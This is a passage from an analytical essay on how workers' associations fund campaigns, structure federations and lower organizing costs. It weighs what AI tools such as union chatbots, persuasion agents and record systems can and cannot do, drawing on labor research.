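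Labor Notes' *It's Time to Tap into Labor's Fortress of Finance* (2022) reports that large US unions had $31.6 billion in net assets in 2021, but that the money was spread across more than ten thousand separate bodies. In the 1990s John Sweeney, then the newly elected head of the AFL-CIO, proposed that its member unions spend 30% of their budgets on organizing. Many refused, and the federation quietly dropped the goal. Both articles argue for more spending on organizing, so they treat the locals' caution as a fault. Members may disagree if their local spends the money defending them against unfair discipline.

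If the workers' association divided its $60 million in the same proportions, the branches would keep $43.2 million and the center would get $16.8 million. If only the center's spending affected the campaign, the chance of winning would fall from 60% to 16.8%, and each worker would pay $600 for a raise with an expected value of $336. To give the center the full $60 million, dues would have to rise to $2,143, which is more than the raise is worth. This is the extreme case, because branches can also spend money on the campaign. They might agree, for example, that each will pay a full-time organizer while it lasts. But the association still has to settle the division before it sets the dues, because the dues it needs depend on the center's share.

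#### Why strike money belongs at the center

The case for pooling money is clearest for strike pay. Suppose a federation has 1,000 branches of 100 workers each, and every worker puts $100 a year into a strike fund. A branch that kept its own money would have $10,000, enough to pay each member $1,000 a week for half a working day. The pooled fund would have $10 million, which could support one branch for 100 weeks or ten branches for ten weeks. If all 1,000 branches went on strike at once, the money would again run out in half a day.

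In 2026, Richard Hooker, a candidate for president of the Teamsters, and his allies proposed moving up to 32% of the national union's income to the locals. Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a members' group that campaigned against the plan, objected in *Proposed Change Would Gut Teamster Finances and Strike Benefits* that it would take $71.5 million a year from the national union, more than the $63.8 million the union had spent on strike benefits the previous year. The head of a Des Moines local, one of the local officers who supported TDU's position, thought the change would kill small locals instead of helping them.

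Bloomberg Law's *Teamsters Re-Elect Trump Ally O’Brien as General President* (2026) reports that Hooker received 46 votes among 1,572 convention delegates. The vote is weak evidence of what the delegates thought about dues, because they were choosing a president and had other things to consider, including the incumbent's ties to the Trump administration. The small local's reasoning is still sound, since a branch that can't afford a strike by itself gains the most from a common fund.

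### Who may call a strike

A branch that could draw on the common fund whenever it liked would be risking other branches' money, so the center needs some control over strikes, or at least over strike pay. One reasonable rule is that a branch needs a vote of its own members to strike and the center's approval to receive strike pay. A branch could still strike without that approval if it was willing to bear the cost itself.

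The center also needs limits on what it can settle in the members' name. Under an old Teamsters rule, members needed a two-thirds majority to reject a contract. According to FreightWaves' *Teamsters committee frees delegates to vote on key constitutional amendments*, delegates partly ended the rule in 1987 but left it in force whenever fewer than half the members voted. The union's leaders later used this exception to ratify a contract with the delivery company UPS. Members had also won the right to vote separately on the local supplements attached to national contracts, but TDU says the union's president changed the constitution so that the leadership could overrule them.

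Delegates eventually removed both powers, as TDU's *Two thirds rule is over* recounts. TDU argues that majority rule gets members better contracts, because an employer can no longer pass an offer with the support of only a third of them. That seems right when turnout is high. When turnout is low, a majority of a few voters can reject a good offer, so the association should make voting easy. AI could help by explaining the offer to each worker in their own language, though someone both sides trust should check the explanation.

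Separate votes on local terms let branches differ without breaking up the campaign. The national agreement could set the $2,000 raise, while each branch negotiates its own shift times. Skocpol (1997), in *Building Community Top-down or Bottom-up?*, identifies this flexibility as a major strength of American federations, in which local and state groups could pursue their own purposes and still cooperate on others.

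The right to leave is another check on the center. *The Delegation Dilemma* asks whether AI agents would set up competing centers when they disliked the existing one, as people sometimes do. In the workers' case, this right is dangerous because a branch that leaves still gets the raise if the campaign succeeds. The association might allow branches to leave only between campaigns and without their share of the strike fund.

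### What AI could supply to a new branch

In 1869 David Royal, a railroad car builder and a member of a brotherhood called the Knights of Pythias, moved to Minneapolis, which had no lodge. That winter he talked to his fellow workers and collected 13 names. He wrote to the order's national leader, who sent him application forms and full instructions. The leader later told him that another member, Jacob Heisser, had just arrived in the city and had written to him with the same idea. The two men worked together, the national leader came to Minneapolis, and the lodge held its founding meeting in July 1870.

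AI could do most of the center's work in this story within a day. An assistant could adapt a standard charter to the branch and to local law, set up the branch's accounts, and explain how to hold a meeting or record a vote. It could translate this material for workers who speak other languages and turn the treasurer's entries into a monthly report to the center. It could also detect that Royal and Heisser were asking the same question in the same city, if both had agreed to let the association use their names.

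*AI on the Union Side* (2026), from the Utility Workers Union of America (UWUA), describes plans for a shared database that would let locals compare wage structures and severance terms before they bargain. The database would also preserve what a local has learned when its leaders change. A separate chatbot for each local would answer routine questions about that local's contract and refer complicated ones to a steward, a worker who represents colleagues to management. These plans have no results yet, but a federation can build such a database better than a branch can, because it could collect contracts from a thousand branches, while a branch has only its own.

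A new branch also needs money before it can collect dues. Software can help the branch do more with that money but can't replace it. The Amazon Labor Union, which workers founded independently, joined the Teamsters in 2024 as an "autonomous" local. Fortune (2024) reports that the Teamsters agreed to fund and support it until it won a contract and began collecting dues.

Cheap office help also has a drawback for the center because branches can get it elsewhere, just as individual workers can get advice elsewhere. Suppose the center asks each branch for $70,000, with $10,000 to cover its services and $60,000 for the campaign. A branch that values the services at $80,000 will pay. But if $30,000 of that value comes from bookkeeping, training and translation that a general AI assistant now does for almost nothing, staying is worth only $50,000 to the branch, and a selfish branch will leave.

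The center should therefore give the office tools away to help new branches start, and use other benefits to keep them paying. Strike pay is the best of these. The contract database could also help if the center shares it only with branches that pay and add their own agreements. So could a vote on the campaign's demands and the right to use a name that employers take seriously. The name matters because even a flawless charter written by an AI cannot convince an employer that 100,000 workers stand behind it.

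### Is a middle tier still necessary?

A central office with 1,000 branches used to need regional officers just to keep in touch with them. An AI system could read 1,000 monthly reports in minutes and identify which branches are losing members, so the association may no longer need a regional tier or the dues to pay for it.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a way to think about this. In their economic model, larger firms can divide work more finely, but people's limited attention makes it harder to work together as the firm grows. In their numerical example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

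m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1,

where y is the average ability of the firm's members to coordinate. At y = 0.75 the best size is six. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 1 or above there is no limit. Twelve specialists in two firms of six produce 165.3 units. Adding to each firm one coordinator, who is poor at the specialists' own work, raises the best size to seven and total output to 182.

If AI improves coordination in the same way, one officer could oversee more branches, and the association could manage with fewer officers or levels. But Imas and colleagues call their formula a little "ad hoc," and it describes firms that hire their workers. They also list three reasons why human organizations are hard to scale: limited attention, knowledge that people find hard to put into words, and private ambitions. AI mostly helps with attention. A written report may still miss that two crews in a plant have stopped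 speaking to each other, and a branch officer seeking reelection has reason to leave it out. AI agents also have trouble coordinating. In one 2025 study that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of them failed on 41–87% of tasks, partly because they lost information when handing work to one another.

The middle tier of the old federations did more than pass on information. Skocpol and colleagues argue that state leaders did most of the recruiting, and that having their own organization gave them credit for the results and a share of the dues. The timing fits this argument. Of 30 federations with usable records, 11 had units in at least 60% of the states before they had enrolled 1% of men or women, and about half reached both marks at around the same time. Only three clearly enrolled the members first. Energetic founders may have produced both the state units and the members, but the state units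 were evidently not bureaucracy added because the federations had grown large.

Members sometimes wanted the middle tier more than the center did. Women's clubs in Maine and Utah formed state federations on their own and pressed the national body to accept them. State bodies gave people far from the founding city some authority of their own. A middle tier is useful but not essential. The Elks and the Moose, two large brotherhoods, did without powerful state lodges, and their city lodges resisted attempts to create them because they wanted to keep direct ties to the center.

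The strongest reason for workers to have a federation is that 1,000 branch delegates cannot negotiate with one another. If each spoke for three minutes, a single round would take 50 hours. Twenty regional councils of 50 branches could each finish a round in two and a half hours and send one delegate to a national committee. AI could summarize 1,000 statements faster than that, but delegates also make trades, such as supporting another region's demand for pensions in return for help with shift times, and they can be held to those trades at the next election.

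AI should make the middle tier smaller and cheaper. The association could keep elected regional councils and a few traveling organizers, and drop most of the clerks who used to copy figures from branch reports into national ones. It makes sense to match the regions to the levels at which the employer makes decisions, so that each council has a particular manager to deal with. An association with only 30 branches and one national employer could probably leave the tier out.

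## Recruiting and serving members: the cost with and without AI

Even with a charter and a bank account, a branch still needs someone to persuade the people who work there to join. *Organizing cost* is what a union or association spends to bring in one new member. The sociologist Eric Blanc estimates that American unions spend between $2,020 and $4,012 on average, in a *Social Policy* excerpt from the 2025 book *We Are the Union*. At the midpoint of $3,016, signing up all 100,000 workers would cost $302 million, which is five times the campaign's budget and more than the $200 million the raise is worth.

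### Why organizing costs so much

Most of the money pays for staff. In *staff-intensive organizing*, paid organizers lead the recruitment, commonly one for every hundred workers the union hopes to sign up. The labor scholar Kate Bronfenbrenner argued that unions with this many staff could still beat hostile employers if they also involved the workers heavily. Suppose an organizer costs $100,000 a year, including travel and an office. An 18-month drive then costs $1,500 for each worker it targets. If half the drives fail, the union spends $3,000 for each worker it organizes.

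Some drives have cost a small fraction of that:

| Drive | What the money bought | Cost per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-intensive drives, average | A newly organized worker | $2,020–$4,012 |
| Steel industry, 1930s | A newly organized worker | $88 |
| 1,800 technical and clerical employees, 1990s | A newly organized worker | $290 |
| Burgerville, a fast-food chain | A first contract | $235 |
| Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, 2022 | An election victory | $14 |

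These are Blanc's figures, with the older ones adjusted for inflation. *Organized Labor at a Crossroads* (Lichtenstein, 2025), a review of the book, repeats the steel figure and describes why organizing was cheap in the 1930s. General Motors had 69 factories with nearly 3,500 workers each, and a few people with leaflets could reach almost everyone on the morning shift. Starbucks now runs about 9,000 coffee shops, whose employees often live far from work and from each other. Blanc thinks video calls and social media make up for much of the distance.

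Blanc recommends *worker-to-worker organizing*, in which workers recruit and teach one another with few paid staff. This looks cheap partly because the workers' time isn't counted. If someone spends 200 unpaid hours recruiting 20 colleagues, and their time is worth $20 an hour, each recruit has cost $200 before the union spends anything. Those hours also contribute to a collective good, so a selfish worker would leave the recruiting to somebody else. The method lowers the union's costs by relying more on people who have motives besides money.

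Blanc helped found an organization that finds such people, and describes it in *The Emergency Workplace Organizing Committee*. Any American worker can fill out its online form, and a volunteer calls back within 72 hours. More than 5,000 workers have contacted the committee since 2020, and in 2023 it handed 65 campaigns, covering more than 7,000 workers, to established unions. It normally has 250 to 300 active volunteers, most of them leftists. They can advise a few hundred workplaces, but an association can't assume that every workforce contains someone like them.

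### Winning an election and winning a contract

The cheapest drive in the table had a different result from the others. In the United States, a union that wins an election gains the right to bargain, but the employer doesn't have to agree to anything. The Amazon workers still had no contract two years after their election, when their union joined the Teamsters. Workers at more than 500 Starbucks shops had voted for a union by December 2025, but according to Lichtenstein the company had not signed a contract after 20 months of bargaining. Burgerville's workers spent $40,000 in all and got a contract that fully covered about 170 of them.

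A cheap drive can be good value even if it usually fails. If organizing costs $290 a worker and leads to a contract one time in ten, the union spends $2,900 for each worker who ends up with a contract. A staff-intensive drive costs slightly more, $3,016 for each such worker, even if it always succeeds. But the union's budget does not include the harm a failed drive does to workers, some of whom may lose their jobs for supporting it.

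Peter Olney, a retired organizing director of the West Coast longshore union, makes a broader criticism in Portside's *Where's the Heat, Where's the Hammer*. He agrees that the number of staff doesn't decide a campaign, but argues that workers need a strong sense that something is wrong and a way to force the employer to give in. He cites an independent union at an Amazon warehouse in Garner, North Carolina, that lost its election by 2,447 votes to 829. The union had organized from within the community, much as Blanc recommends in his book, but the employer held anti-union meetings around the clock.

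Lichtenstein points out that worker-to-worker organizing is more like staff-led organizing than it sounds. Union staff have always needed workers to persuade their coworkers to sign union cards, and workers who start by themselves usually end up needing an established union's lawyers and money. Lichtenstein also worries that the approach attracts a narrow group. Most of the campaigns that the volunteer committee handed over were in universities, cultural institutions, health care and upscale shops, whose well-educated employees make up about 15% of wage earners.

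Blanc wants unions to hire more organizers in total but assign fewer to each campaign, and to accept more defeats. Unions now win at least 70% of their elections, which he takes as a sign that they are too cautious. Winning only 45% of 2,000 elections would give them 900 victories, compared with 700 from winning 70% of 1,000.

However, counting victories favors small workplaces. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union that trains its members as organizers, unionized 9,741 workers in 212 units between 2018 and 2023, or about 46 workers per unit. In November 2024, 10,000 nurses at a single Michigan hospital system voted to join the Teamsters. Blanc replies that most Americans now work in fairly small establishments, so unions can't grow much by organizing only large ones. That seems right for a national union movement, but the 100,000 workers are trying to influence a particular employer, and they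 would gain little from victories at scattered cafes that the employer could afford to close.

### How many workers the unions' money could organize

Blanc cites an estimate, probably a little too high, that American unions hold about $13.4 billion in liquid assets. If they spent 30% of that, or $4.02 billion, at a cost of $3,016 per worker, they would organize 1.33 million people.

To see what AI could add, let s be the share of the work, measured by cost, that AI takes over. Let r be what AI costs as a fraction of what people cost for the same work. The price of organizing a worker becomes

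3,016 × (1 − s + s × r).

If AI does half the work at a tenth of the cost, the cost per worker falls from $3,016 to $1,659 (3,016 × 0.55), and the same budget pays to organize 2.4 million workers. The table shows the results under other assumptions, starting from the 14.7 million union members (10.0% of employees) reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026).

| Assumption | Price per worker | Workers organized | Union density afterward |
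|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $3,016 | 1.33 million | 10.9% |
| AI does a third of the work at a tenth of the cost | $2,111 | 1.9 million | 11.3% |
| AI does half the work at a tenth of the cost | $1,659 | 2.4 million | 11.6% |
| AI does half the work for nothing | $1,508 | 2.7 million | 11.8% |
| AI does all the work at a tenth of the cost | $302 | 13.3 million | 19.1% |
| Worker-to-worker organizing at the 1990s price | $290 | 13.9 million | 19.4% |

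Once AI does half the work cheaply, making the AI free would save only another $151 per worker, because people would still do the other half at a cost of $1,508. The share of the work that AI can take over matters most. Even if AI did all of it at a tenth of the cost, organizing would still cost slightly more than it did in the 1990s drive, which used no AI.

The last row is extrapolated from a single drive among 1,800 employees. It assumes that the ten-millionth worker would be as easy to recruit as the first thousand. That is very unlikely, because unions and volunteers start where support is strongest. But even at three times the price, this method would organize 4.6 million people, almost twice as many as the staff-intensive method with AI doing half the work.

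For the 100,000 workers, AI would lower the cost from $302 million to $166 million, still nearly three times the campaign's budget. Organizing them at $290 each would cost $29 million and leave $31 million for everything else. The association therefore needs workers who recruit other workers, not just software for a conventional staff, and it should judge each AI tool by how much it helps those recruiters.

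### Union growth in 2025

Recent American figures suggest that something besides money is holding unions back. According to Bloomberg Government's *Unionizing Set to Fall Due to Economic, Political Headwinds* (2026), union elections fell from 1,938 in 2024 to 1,372 in 2025, and the number of workers organized through them fell by nearly 40%, to 65,542. At $3,016 each, organizing that many workers would cost about $198 million, a twentieth of the $4.02 billion. At this pace, unions would need 20 years to organize 1.33 million people.

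The lawyers and researchers in the article blame a weaker job market, fear among immigrant workers, and a federal labor board that lacked enough members to decide cases for much of the year. Cheaper recruitment would do little about these problems, and it might lead unions to file more cases with a board that already has a backlog.

But the Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025* reports that the number of workers with union representation rose by 463,000 in 2025, to 16.5 million. The two figures count different things. The elections create new bargaining units, mostly at private employers. The representation figure includes public employees and people who took jobs at workplaces that already had a union, and it subtracts those who left. Union density among federal workers rose from 29.9% to 31.1%, even as the government tried to end many of their contracts.

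The representation figure comes from a household survey, which had no data for October 2025. When the Economic Policy Institute left October out of the 2024 figures too, the increase was 439,000. That is a small change for a survey to detect, from 11.1% to 11.2% of employees, so it is weak evidence that representation grew.

The difference between representation and membership is more useful to an organizer. About 1.8 million people work under a union contract but do not belong to the union. That is more than the 1.33 million people unions could organize with 30% of their liquid assets, and recruiting them requires no election or first contract. Some have surely refused already, but an association with limited money should ask them before it starts a drive somewhere new.

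### Which jobs AI can take over

Organizers begin a drive by finding contacts and holding first conversations. They then train some workers as leaders, answer legal questions, and keep records of who supports the union. If the union wins, it has to bargain for a contract and handle *grievances*, members' formal complaints that the employer has broken the contract.

AI is best suited to finding contacts, answering routine questions and keeping records. Blanc does not break down the $3,016 by task. If these three tasks account for a third of it and AI does them at a tenth of the cost, the total falls only to $2,111.

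Organizations could use software to contact large numbers of people before the current generation of AI. On the evening of March 13, 2020, NDWA Labs (2021), part of the National Domestic Workers Alliance, messaged 59,159 American domestic workers to ask if they were worried about the coronavirus. By the next morning 11,558 of them, about one in five, had replied. That is an excellent response rate, but the alliance already had these workers' names and numbers, and it messaged them when almost everyone was worried.

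The alliance has since built an AI adviser called Ask Aya. Alistair Stephenson, the alliance's strategy chief, says in a University of Oxford (2026) podcast that organizers used to rely on door-knocking scripts and flyers about workers' rights, which were effective but hard to tailor or use at scale. Ask Aya does some of this early work in English and Spanish. According to Bridgespan's *How Communities Led the National Domestic Workers Alliance's Use of AI* (2026), it helps workers ask for a raise or draft a contract, and hands the conversation to a person at certain points.

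Ask Aya is one of the few such tools with published results. Anthropic, whose AI model the tool uses, reported them in a case study, *National Domestic Workers Alliance helps domestic workers advocate for better pay*. In a trial with 35 workers, 93% applied the advice, 61% felt they had more influence over their pay, 50% felt readier to resolve conflicts and 25% negotiated a raise. Some of these percentages are impossible with 35 people, but all of them fit 28, so probably 28 people answered and seven of them got a raise.

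Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the seven would have got the raise anyway, since people who volunteer to test a pay adviser may already be planning to ask for one. The alliance has trouble measuring more because it deletes users' conversations after seven days. Its product director told Anthropic that losing this data is a significant handicap for a nonprofit. The loss is probably worth accepting, because many domestic workers are immigrants who would avoid a tool that kept records on them.

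A raise that one nanny negotiates also goes only to that nanny. This makes Ask Aya a promising member benefit, but the results don't show that it attracts new members. It had about 2,200 users at the time of the case study, and the alliance hopes to reach a tenth of the country's 2.2 million domestic workers.

#### Training, advice and records

Training workers to lead is harder to hand over to AI, because they learn mostly by practicing on each other. The Public and Commercial Services Union, which represents British civil servants, tried a chatbot that plays a coworker who has not joined the union and then gives feedback on the conversation. Nine union representatives tested it, according to *Augmenting union education with AI*, from the Trades Union Congress, Britain's main union federation. All nine thought it could be useful, especially to new representatives who were nervous about approaching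 people. The union did not measure whether the nine representatives recruited more members afterward.

Having volunteers practice with a chatbot may still be one of the best uses of AI in a worker-to-worker drive. If practice makes 1,000 volunteers a little better at talking to their colleagues, the association benefits without replacing any of them. It could test this by giving the chatbot to a random half of its volunteers and counting how many members each half recruits.

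The British teachers' union NASUWT has a chatbot that answers questions using only pages the union has approved. Teachers can usually call for advice only at lunchtime or after school, so the union's advisers get most of their calls at those times. TUC's *How are unions using AI?* says the chatbot can free advisers for urgent cases, but gives no figures. An American equivalent, the Workers Lab chatbot, also shows organizers what workers are asking about.

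The Utility Workers Union of America's largest local, with nearly 8,000 members, has used AI to turn years of grievance files into searchable records of the supervisor, the workplace, the part of the contract at issue and the settlement. The union says the local can now spot a supervisor who disciplines unusually many people, or a department that keeps breaking the same safety rule. This could help recruitment by showing organizers where to go first, such as a department where 14 people have lost overtime pay. The union has not published how much time the system saves.

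Most unions have not got even this far. Most participants at the TUC workshop said their unions were still testing AI tools, often with staff trying them separately and without approval. They mentioned a shortage of technical specialists, poorly organized data and skepticism among staff. Some of these obstacles will shrink as the tools improve, but an AI system can't find a department's grievances if nobody wrote them down.

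#### What remains for people

Bargaining also needs people, because the employer has to believe that the union's negotiator can get members to accept a deal or refuse to work. AI can help by comparing the employer's offer with the union's standard terms, as one tool discussed at the TUC workshop does. Someone also has to attend grievance meetings. TUC's *Marketing automation for trade unions* recommends automating routine messages to give staff more time for organizing and representation, which it says unions can't and shouldn't automate.

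Lower service costs also help an association recover what it spent on recruitment. Suppose a member pays $600 a year and costs $300 a year to serve. The association then needs about ten years to recover an organizing cost of $3,016. If AI cuts the organizing cost to $1,659 and the annual service cost to $200, it needs just over four years. Even four years is too long in a warehouse where most people leave within two, unless their replacements also join.

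### Can an AI hold the first conversation?

To do half the work in a staff-intensive drive, AI would probably have to take over many of the conversations too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was better at changing people's attitudes than laypeople or elite competitive debaters were. The researchers also had it compete with a professional canvassing firm at getting people to give to charity.

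The canvassers had to type, which took away much of what makes a visit effective. The comparison is therefore fair only for a union that would otherwise send text messages rather than a coworker. The same study cites earlier evidence that fact-filled conversations are better at changing attitudes than at getting people to act. For the charity experiment, the researchers therefore gave the AI concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. An organizer in the workers' campaign would find that hard to copy, because an honest account of what one worker's $600 achieves is not very motivating.

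*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) comes closer to recruitment. In two British experiments, people exchanged between two and ten messages with an AI about one of eight political issues and could then sign a real petition. The researchers also offered harder tests of commitment, such as giving away part of the participation payment or clicking repeatedly to earn three pence a click for the organization behind the petition. These are sensible ways to measure whether people will do more than agree, but nobody in the experiments faced a risk like that of losing a job for signing a union card.

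The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas workers can ignore a message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates getting people to engage from persuading them once they do. Many people may not want to engage with an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine hearing from a campaign they disagreed with, through either a person or a chatbot, and found they reacted worse to the chatbot. Workers may be more forgiving of a chatbot from an association that is on their side, especially if it says at once that it is an AI.

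A made-up example shows why the first step matters. Suppose an association messages 1,000 workers at $1 each, 20% of them talk to the AI, and 25% of those join. It gains 50 members at $20 per member. If coworkers and organizers instead visited all 1,000 workers at $100 a visit, talked to 80% of them, and persuaded 70% of those to join, the association would gain 560 members at about $179 per member.

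Recruiting with the AI costs far less per member, but it signs up only a twentieth of the workforce, which is too few to win an election. If the association then visits everyone who has not joined, it still has to make 950 visits and saves only about 4% of the cost. The saving would be much larger if the AI could tell visitors whom to see first and what worried each person. An association should therefore consider how many visits a tool eliminates or makes more successful, as well as how cheaply it brings in the easiest recruits.

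*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) similarly found that adding AI to the petition site Change.org changed what people produced but not what their petitions achieved. This suggests that most campaigns were held back by something other than how well the petition was written.

### Does cheaper coordination end free riding?

Some writers expect AI to change collective action more fundamentally. Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, suggests that AI could reduce the cost of organizing and make it harder for governments and other institutions to ignore the public. AI might find groups that want the same thing but rarely work together, or identify the week when pressure on a legislature would matter most. Supporters could learn from such a system, for example, that 5,000 more calls by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing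 from 32% to 47%.

That information would help a campaign decide where to put its effort, but it would not give a selfish person a reason to call. If the same figures applied to the workers' raise, each call would increase the chance of winning by 0.15/5,000, or 0.00003. A call would then be worth $6,000 to the whole workforce and six cents to the worker who makes it. A precise forecast might discourage people by showing them how little one call adds.

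Peixoto proposes another tool against free riding, a verified record of who has made calls, given money or knocked on doors. People who will contribute if others do could then see that others were contributing. This should work on the many people who match others' contributions in experiments, but not on those who give nothing regardless. Peixoto also suggests cryptographic methods that would show a group's total effort without exposing individuals, which would matter a great deal to workers who fear their employer.

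None of these systems exists on a large scale, as Peixoto acknowledges. He describes them as "leverage" for movements that already exist, and warns that opponents with more money may build them first. He compares them to the special telephone lines that American civil rights groups rented in the 1960s. Activists in the South used the lines to report violence without going through white operators, who often blocked or listened in on their calls. The FBI tapped the lines, but they were still valuable because the movement decided how to use them. The lines helped a movement that was already organized act faster, and AI will probably do more for associations that have members than for people who have yet to form one.

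Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is more optimistic. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining took little enough time and money. In Krier's hypothetical example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the AI agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a collective price for accepting the pollution. Krier argues that this would solve the collective action problem "instantly."

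That depends on who has to pay. If the factory needs the residents' permission, they can sell it, and each of them can receive a payment that outsiders do not get, so free riding is not the main difficulty. But suppose the factory already has the right to pollute, clean air is worth $1,000 to each resident, and the factory would stop for $6 million, or $600 per resident. A resident whose agent reports that clean air is worth nothing saves $600 and will probably get the clean air anyway, if the others pay. Faster agents would not remove this incentive to misreport.

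Krier recognizes that someone has to decide who holds the right at the start, and leaves that decision to law and democratic politics. Workers who want a raise are more like the residents who have to pay. Their ability to refuse work gives them bargaining power, but they first have to bear the cost of organizing the refusal.

Even residents with something to sell may hold out for more. Krier's remedy is a bargaining club in which each member privately states the least they would accept, and software turns the answers into a single offer. If the sale goes ahead, everyone receives the same price. Most members therefore gain nothing by exaggerating, but the one with the highest minimum can, contrary to Krier's argument that nobody does. If three neighbors would accept $100, $200 and $900, the lowest common price that satisfies them all is $900. The third neighbor could ask for $1,000 and get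 it if the buyer was willing to pay. Krier would charge people a fee that rises with the price they claim, but someone would have to be able to collect it.

The club could still help the workers once they have an association. Before a negotiation, each member could privately tell an AI assistant the smallest raise they would accept without a strike. The bargaining committee would learn that, say, 70% would settle for $1,700 and only 20% for $1,200, without anyone having to tell colleagues they were ready to give in. Some members would exaggerate to push the committee toward a higher demand. The committee could discourage this by also asking how many days they would strike for that raise.

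## Keeping members active and in control when AI does the office work

One objection to automating an association's work is that members come to trust one another by doing it together, so an association that hands the work to software could save money but end up weaker. A worker may tell an AI assistant that they would strike for ten days, but whether they hold out will depend partly on how well they know the people striking with them.

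### What slow organizing builds

The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci (2017) makes this argument about protest movements in *Twitter and Tear Gas*. She compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and fix ropes for inexperienced climbers on Mount Everest. The climbers get higher than they could by themselves, but they lack the skills to cope when something goes wrong.

Dozens of volunteers spent months preparing the 1963 March on Washington, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Is it now too easy to organize mass protest?* (2018), a review of Tufekci's book. Organizers can now fill a square using a hashtag, without that work. Tufekci thinks movements therefore miss out on *network internalities*, her term for the trust and the practice in making decisions that people gain by solving problems together over time. She thinks they also lose the credible threat that a big march used to pose,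 because people who could organize one could probably also disrupt business or swing an election.

Her main evidence is that protests organized online often get stuck repeating their first tactic. After the authorities expelled protesters from Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013, people met in neighborhood forums and took turns speaking, but they had no accepted way to make decisions, and ordinary people drifted away. The protesters saved the park, at least temporarily, but the ruling party stepped up its organizing and won two major elections in less than a year. The American civil rights movement, by contrast, moved from a bus boycott to sit-ins to freedom rides between 1955 and 1964.

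This comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to technology, because many recent protesters rejected leaders on principle. At Occupy Wall Street, some objected even to a council of working groups. Tufekci acknowledges this. She does not regard the movements as failures, and she sees advantages in having no leaders. Egypt's government invited Wael Ghonim, who had founded an important protest page on Facebook, to the presidential palace in 2011. He could not have sold out the protesters even if he had wanted to, because he had no authority over them. The Waging Nonviolence review suggests adding ideas about participatory decision-making to her analysis, since a group may be able to learn to make decisions without handing them to leaders.

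The workers' association would elect officers, so it could change tactics even if software kept its books. Tufekci also writes that people gain network internalities from almost any task, even a trivial one, if they have to solve problems and make decisions together. A secretary gains very little of that kind from typing up minutes alone at home. The association could let AI type the minutes and lose little, as long as members still do other things together.

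### Mobilizing people and developing leaders

The political scientist Hahrie Han's 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*, as summarized by the Commons Library, distinguishes between two ways of getting people involved. *Mobilizing* means getting already willing people to take an action, such as signing a petition. *Organizing* means developing people's motivation and skills so that they can take on more and lead others.

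Han spent two years studying six pairs of local chapters in two national associations, one for environmentalists and one for doctors. The chapters in each pair worked on the same issue in similar communities, but one was much better at getting people involved. *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a forum post that quotes her book at length, reports that all three high-engagement environmental chapters held events that combined politics with socializing, such as dinners and bike rides, and none of the low-engagement ones did.

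The more active chapters also let volunteers plan events, while the others tended to give them things to do alone, such as research or posting on Facebook. One interviewee said that a staff member gives activists tasks and "tells them what to do so that it's easy for them." An AI assistant would be very good at assigning tasks this way, and an organization that used one could make the same mistake with many more volunteers.

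At one chapter's phone-banking night, activists spent the first 15 to 30 minutes chatting over snacks. A man who finished his calls early stayed to support his friends. An AI system could have made all the calls sooner, but the activists would have stayed home instead of spending the evening together.

Twelve chapters are a small sample, and the cause could run the other way. Han notes that the less active chapters could not attract enough people to make a social event worthwhile. Her three field experiments are better evidence of cause. *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* reports that people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when an organization created a "relational" context. Han told Good Authority that this included responding to people's goals, referring to a shared past and inviting them to open up. AI could do all of that in 100,000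 personal messages. The messages might work at first, but members who opened up and then learned that nobody had read their replies would have good reason to ignore the next message.

A larger study covers the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization with 750,000 members and about 12,500 volunteer leadership posts, or one for every 60 members. At that rate the 100,000 workers would need almost 1,700 leaders. *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010) surveyed the club's 343 local groups to find out why some involved more people than others. Groups had more participants if they had more core activists, worked as a team at the leadership level and raised more money locally. Money transferred from the wider organization showed no such link. In the model with the most controls, a group with twice as many core activists had about 23% more participants.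 The survey covers only one point in time, so part of this link may come from participation producing activists.

An association can use both technology and volunteers. Han found that the most active chapters both mobilized and organized. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign was famous for its use of data, but Han and her coauthor Elizabeth McKenna also credit the 30,000 volunteers who led 10,000 neighborhood teams and brought 2.2 million people into the campaign.

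### From membership federations to managed advocacy

The old American federations gave many people practice in leading. Skocpol estimates in The American Prospect that in 1955 the 20 largest federations alone had 3% to 5% of US adults in leadership roles. The biggest had as many as 15,000 to 17,000 local chapters, and Skocpol writes in *Voice and Inequality* that each chapter needed 12 to 18 officers and committee leaders a year. These people, many with blue-collar jobs, learned to run meetings, keep records and handle money.

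From the 1960s, professionally managed advocacy groups replaced many such federations. The number of national associations rose from about 6,000 in 1960 to 23,000 in 1990, but most of the new ones had few or no local chapters. A founder could start with a foundation grant, hire lawyers and lobbyists, and raise money through computerized mailings. Leaders no longer needed volunteers to collect dues, so they had little reason to recruit them or share power with them. AI could have the same effect on an association that still has branches, because its leaders would need the remaining volunteers less.

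Technology was only one cause of the change. Most of the old federations excluded people by race and separated men from women, and in a 1997 survey 90% of Americans said they would be very unlikely to join a group with a history of racial discrimination. The Vietnam War divided the generations, and new federal laws and lawsuits rewarded groups that employed experts. Some organizations also combined the new methods, such as professional fundraising, with large federations of chapters. Skocpol names the National Rifle Association and the National Right to Life Committee as examples.

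Defenders of the newer groups point out that these groups speak for causes and people the old federations ignored. Skocpol agrees, but argues that most of the gain in influence went to wealthy and well-educated Americans, who are the most likely to send checks. An association of ordinary workers can't count on large checks, and it needs members who do more than give money.

#### Replacing the secretary and treasurer

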